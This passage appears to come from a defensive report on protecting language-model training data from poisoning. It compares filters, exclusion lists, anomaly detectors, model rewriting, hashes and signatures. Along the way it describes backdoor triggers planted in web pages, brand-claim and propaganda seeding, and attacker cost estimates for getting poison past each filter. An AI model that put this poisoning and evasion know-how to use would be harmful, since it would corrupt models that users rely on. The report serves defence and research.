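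Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial data service, supplies some of the data these rules need. Its announcement *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a score for how likely editors are to revert each new revision. In its example, a revision has a 74% probability of being reverted, so a cautious customer would wait for the next one. The feed also counts "citation needed" notices in English articles and flags new articles that no patroller has approved. That flag expires when an article is 90 days old, even if nobody has reviewed it, and the hoax record showed that a patroller's approval does not guarantee accuracy. The announcement gives no error rate for the revert score. Because the score is designed to detect vandalism, it will probably miss a fluent false claim with a footnote.

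### Separating comments and comparing crawls

Ordinary websites have no public edit history, so a developer has to look at the page itself. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text before filtering, then either dropping the comments or filtering them more strictly. This should be practical, because the researchers could locate comments in saved pages well enough to replace them with planted ones.

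Dropping comments would remove little from most sites, because few pages have comments and the article on each page would remain. Forums and question-and-answer sites would lose much more, because strangers wrote nearly everything on them. Dropping comments also removes honest corrections, such as one from a gardener who tried Rosamund's fertiliser and whose plants still have black spot.

Scoring comments separately would filter out more of this text, because a 37-word comment barely affects the score of a whole page but would entirely determine its own. A well-written lie could still pass, so the developer would also need to give comments less weight in the training mix.

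Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to any page with a comment form that doesn't require an account. This seems worse than separating the comments, since it would penalise the rose grower's article for the form underneath it.

Another of their proposals is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag those with new comments. Most new comments are honest, so a flag is weak evidence until the developer combines it with other evidence, such as 200 pages that all gained a comment about the same fertiliser in one month. The method also can't work on pages the crawler is visiting for the first time.

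A later copy is more useful than an earlier one because if a comment has disappeared, someone may have removed it as spam. Comparing the two copies can also find some deleted reviews.

Graf and colleagues tested none of these measures. A developer could test them with few resources by planting marked text in saved pages and comparing the results with and without each measure.

Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how often one visitor can post and moderating repetitive comments. Most pages with comment software use WordPress, so stricter default settings in WordPress would protect many sites and the developers who crawl them.

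### Domain exclusion lists

A domain exclusion list names sites whose pages the developer drops before training. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl for known propaganda sites and filtering out those sites. It considers this most urgent for smaller developers and makers of open models, who depend more on public data and often check it less thoroughly.

Excluding a site is fast and takes little computing power because software needs to check only each page's address. It also works well for a site like the English Pravda site, which has very little worth keeping. But it misses copies on other sites, and most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX was not on known government or news sites.

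Searching for the wording would catch more of the copies, but it would also remove more useful text. Removing every match would take out only 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, but up to 24% of those that mention particular leaders or institutions. A model trained on the rest might know less about China's government, and some of the lost documents would be critical articles that quote official statements.

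There is little direct evidence that exclusion lists improve a model's answers. The list that GDI gave Claude had no clear effect on how often its answers agreed with false claims, and it applied only to web searches. A test on training data would require two models, one trained with the listed sites and one without. NewsGuard, which sells such safeguards, claims in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) that they "completely" detoxify models.

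Someone also has to decide which sites belong on the list. Some entries can come from European Union sanctions, which blocked RT and Sputnik after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But an official list has no effect on a model or its search tool until the developer applies it. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned outlets.

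Lists that rate news outlets are more controversial. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) has a list of about 2,000 sites for advertisers. According to InfluenceWatch, an advocacy website run by a conservative research group, critics say the list associates factual right-leaning outlets with disinformation. A developer who adopts someone else's list also adopts its mistakes and political judgments. It would be safer to record a reason, a date and the evidence for every entry, and to separate sites that impersonate news outlets from sites that merely have strong opinions.

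Lists made by hand are also scarce in smaller languages. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) estimates a source's reliability from how Wikipedia's editors use it in several language editions. This method could cover languages with no list, but it would also inherit the editors' mistakes, such as their many citations of Pravda sites.

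The NSA and its partners say that choosing which domains to trust is ad hoc and insufficient. They recommend relying on consensus instead, for example by accepting an image's caption only if the same image and caption appear together on many websites. That makes sense for captions, because an attacker would have to control many sites. Consensus works badly for news and opinion. A state news agency's article that appears on 500 sites would pass, as would a product claim posted by a large network of fake accounts, but an accurate report published by only one local newspaper would fail.

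### Duplicates, quality scores and anomaly detectors

Developers already remove duplicates to save computing time and avoid repetition, so any protection this gives against copied articles takes no extra work. Removing duplicates gave no protection against the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. A developer who wants to count how many sites carry a text has to do so before removing duplicates, since only one copy may remain afterwards.

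Quality classifiers are a poor defence against planted text for the reason that makes them useful elsewhere: they reward clear writing.

The NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detectors, programs that look for examples unlike the rest of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three of them on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones from a set of mathematics instructions. Each detector could flag 2% of the data, about the true share of poison. Most versions found no poisoned examples at all. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed most of the poison. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

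The poisoned examples looked like ordinary training data and contained nothing harmful or garbled. They were also far more concentrated than poison in a web corpus is likely to be. A detector that fails when one example in 50 is poisoned has little chance of working when only one in several million is.

Detectors that look for patterns shared by many examples seem more promising. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for collections of captioned images. Poisoned examples have to push a model in the same direction, which tends to leave measurable relationships among them, and the filter relies on these. It suppressed a variety of attacks in tests with 19 configurations and kept substantially more clean data than some competing methods. But it removed honest data from collections that contained no poison, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to get around it. These results don't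 show how well the idea would work on text alone.

### Rewriting pages with a model

Some developers train on web pages that an AI model has paraphrased, mainly to improve the writing. Graf and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing also removes poison. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, split each page into passages of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

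| Planted text | Pages tested | Share in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

The rewriting removed anything a careful editor would take for a mistake, including the random characters and the trigger strings, which had no meaning to paraphrase. A faithful paraphrase preserves a brand claim because the claim is an ordinary sentence.

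Rewriting is a strong defence against the gibberish backdoor. If 1.2% of the planted documents survive, an attacker who needs 250 has to get about 20,800 past the earlier filters. On the original estimate for random web pages, the number of attempts rises from 186,000 to about 15.5 million. These figures are rough because the 1.2% is based on only three surviving pages. Rewriting is a weaker defence against the brand claims. The lowest dose given to the largest model was about 10,000 short comments, and an attacker would have to get only about 15,300 past the earlier filters to deliver it.

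A trigger made of normal words would probably survive rewriting more often than a meaningless one. Hu and colleagues found that triggers that occur naturally in users' requests also made much stronger backdoors, so rewriting may not work best against the most dangerous attacks.

Rewriting only helps if the developer leaves the original pages out of the training mix. It requires running a model over every page, which is expensive for billions of documents, and the model may introduce errors. Rewriting also changes the wording that investigators use to trace a campaign, so a developer who rewrites pages should keep the originals and record which one each rewritten page came from.

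### Hashes and harmless changes

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The maintainer of a dataset calculates a hash for each item when collecting it. Anyone who downloads the item later calculates the hash again and discards the item if the two don't match.

Publishing a hash of each image prevents attacks in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces the images on it, but only if people who download the images check the hashes. Carlini and colleagues found that two older collections of face images already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

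Rejecting every image whose hash has changed can discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared a copy of the image dataset CC-3M from 2018 with what was online in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62% of the available images. Owners often resize, crop or compress images for harmless reasons. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can make a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

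A hash check can also fail because the hash itself is wrong. Users reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that a checksum file for the September 2025 snapshot of English Wikipedia was 476 bytes, down from 124 kilobytes a month earlier. A developer needs a procedure for such cases, because staff who see frequent false alarms may start to ignore failed checks.

Hashes are less useful against planted text in web crawls. If Rosamund's comment was already on the page when the crawler copied it, the hash is computed from the page with the comment included. Hashes can still show whether anyone has altered the corpus after collection. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping the records in a signed database that allows additions but not silent changes, checking it before each training run, and stopping the run if the check fails.

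### Signatures and truth

Content credentials record who made a file and how. A publisher's software lists details such as the author, the date and any edits, links them to the file with a hash, and signs the record with a key that only the publisher has. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record came from the publisher and that neither the record nor the file has changed.

If RT had signed its January 2023 article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, a developer could verify that RT had published it and that nobody had altered it since, but the article's central claim would still be false. A signature proves only origin and integrity, so propaganda can carry a valid one. The NSA and its partners warn that credentials alone don't show whether content is true.

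A signature would still help a developer detect a forged article attributed to a real newspaper. It would also let a developer who had decided to exclude RT recognise signed copies on other websites. But a site that wanted to hide where its articles came from could remove the credentials. Text extraction would normally discard them too, so the developer would have to check them on the saved page and store the result separately.

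Preferring signed text in general would be a mistake. Governments and large publishers can easily afford the signing software, while the owner of the rose-pruning page may never have heard of it. State media would gain from such a rule without becoming any more accurate.

Wikipedia's edit histories show who added a sentence and when, so a developer can look for text from accounts that Wikipedia later banned, but the remaining text may still be false. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* likewise describes the signals as context for editorial decisions, not as filters or judgments of accuracy.

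### Source lists, licensed feeds and disclosure

A source list records which crawls, sites and snapshots a developer used, and on what dates. A developer who learns of a new campaign can use the list to check which models it may have reached, and outsiders can do the same if the developer publishes it. Ettinger and colleagues published both the source list and the filters for Olmo 3.

Graf and colleagues warn that this openness also helps attackers, who can use the same filters to choose their pages. A developer can reduce that risk by publishing the sources and dates while keeping the exact filter settings private.

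The NSA and its partners suggest that organisations ask dataset and model suppliers to certify that they know of no compromised data. A supplier who never looked for compromised data could honestly sign such a certificate, so a description of how the supplier searched and what it found would be more useful. The agencies also recommend asking for evidence that a supplier's filters work.

Wikimedia Enterprise announced in January 2026 that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were partners. Their licences let them receive revert scores and other signals as well as the text, but this doesn't mean they use the signals to screen their training data.

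Reddit has licensed its posts to companies including Google and OpenAI. National Law Review reports that licensed partners must use a "Compliance API", which notifies them when users delete content, and MediaPost describes the terms similarly. Reddit's chief legal officer told Fortune (2025) that the licences let Reddit enforce its users' right to delete their posts.

These details became public through a lawsuit in which Reddit accuses Anthropic of training on posts it scraped without a licence between 2021 and 2024. Whatever the court decides, someone who scrapes a site isn't notified when content is later deleted.

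Reddit's system was designed for privacy, and a marketer who secretly promotes hormone treatments has no reason to delete the posts. A feed meant to protect against poisoning also needs to pass on removals by moderators, ideally with the reason. The notice has to arrive before training, because deleting a post from the corpus doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

### Matching defences to attacks

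None of the evidence on these defences measures how much real poisoning they stop in a working training pipeline. In the table, "measured in use" means researchers measured some effect on a real dataset, and "in use, effect unknown" means the defence exists but nobody seems to have published such a measurement.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a wiki snapshot | Short-lived edits timed for the snapshot | Hoaxes and paid edits that last for months | Merely proposed, with estimates from past edits |
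| Copying a wiki in random order | Edits timed for the snapshot | Edits that last a day or that attackers repeat | Merely proposed, with estimates from past edits |
| Revert scores | Obvious vandalism | Fluent false claims | In use, effect unknown |
| Separating comments | Comment campaigns | Sponsored articles and attackers' own sites | Merely proposed |
| Comparing crawls | Sudden waves of comments, and text that moderators later delete | Pages with only one copy | Merely proposed |
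| Domain exclusion lists | Known campaign sites | Copies elsewhere and unknown sites | Tested only in experiments, on retrieval |
| Consensus checks | Content on a few sites | Widely copied propaganda | Merely proposed |
| Removing duplicates | The same text on many pages | Reworded text and short comments | Tested only in experiments |
| Quality classifiers | Badly written spam | Clear, fluent lies | Tested only in experiments |
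| Anomaly detectors | Text unlike the rest of the data | Natural-looking poison | Tested only in experiments |
| Rewriting by a model | Gibberish and meaningless triggers | About two-thirds of brand claims | Tested only in experiments |
| Hashes | Changes made after collection | Text planted before collection | Measured in use, but only the cost |
| Content credentials | Forged or altered articles | False articles with genuine signatures | Merely proposed for training text |
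| Edit histories | Text from suspicious or banned accounts | Accounts that nobody has caught | Tested only in experiments, on hoaxes |
| Licensed feeds | Posts deleted before training | Posts that stay up | In use, effect unknown |

For a developer with little money, the best starting point is probably a month's delay for wikis, separate treatment of comments, a short list of known campaign sites and a record of where every document came from. All four are cheap and cover different routes of attack. Rewriting documents is worth including if the developer already does it to improve quality. None of these measures would reliably stop a plausible claim repeated across thousands of ordinary-looking pages.

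### Small languages and minority sources

Strict filters do the most damage in languages with little text. A developer can discard half of the English web and still have trillions of words, but may need nearly all the text available in Icelandic or Wolof. These languages also need more protection from poisoning. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they tested were easier to poison than the English one, and that multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

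Strict filtering can increase the share of poisoned text. Suppose a language has 100,000 web pages, and an attacker planted 1,000 of them. A quality filter trained mainly on English keeps only 20% of the honest pages, because many are short or informal. It keeps 80% of the planted pages, because the attacker used a language model to write polished articles. The filtered corpus has 19,800 honest pages and 800 planted ones, so the planted share has risen from 1% to almost 4%.

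Communities within a large language face the same problem. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning by Birhane and colleagues that, without careful analysis of context, filters "are likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences". A filter that rejects pages with slurs, for instance, may also reject accounts by people who have been called those slurs. Scoring sources by reputation has a similar bias, because a community newspaper that few other sites link to may score no better than a spam site. If a group discusses its history mainly on forums, dropping all comments could remove much of what its members have written about themselves.

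A developer can measure this harm before accepting a filter by counting the pages it removes in each language, region and type of site, and by having people who know the language read a sample. If the filter removes 5% of English pages and 60% of Welsh ones, the threshold for Welsh is probably wrong. Giving a doubtful source less weight is safer than deleting it, because the text remains available if the suspicion is mistaken.

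Leaving text in small languages unfiltered would also harm their speakers, because they would get the models that are easiest to poison. Human review is more practical for these languages than for English, because no team can read billions of English pages. A team could check the few hundred sites that supply most of the text in a small language, and ask local libraries, newspapers and broadcasters for more.
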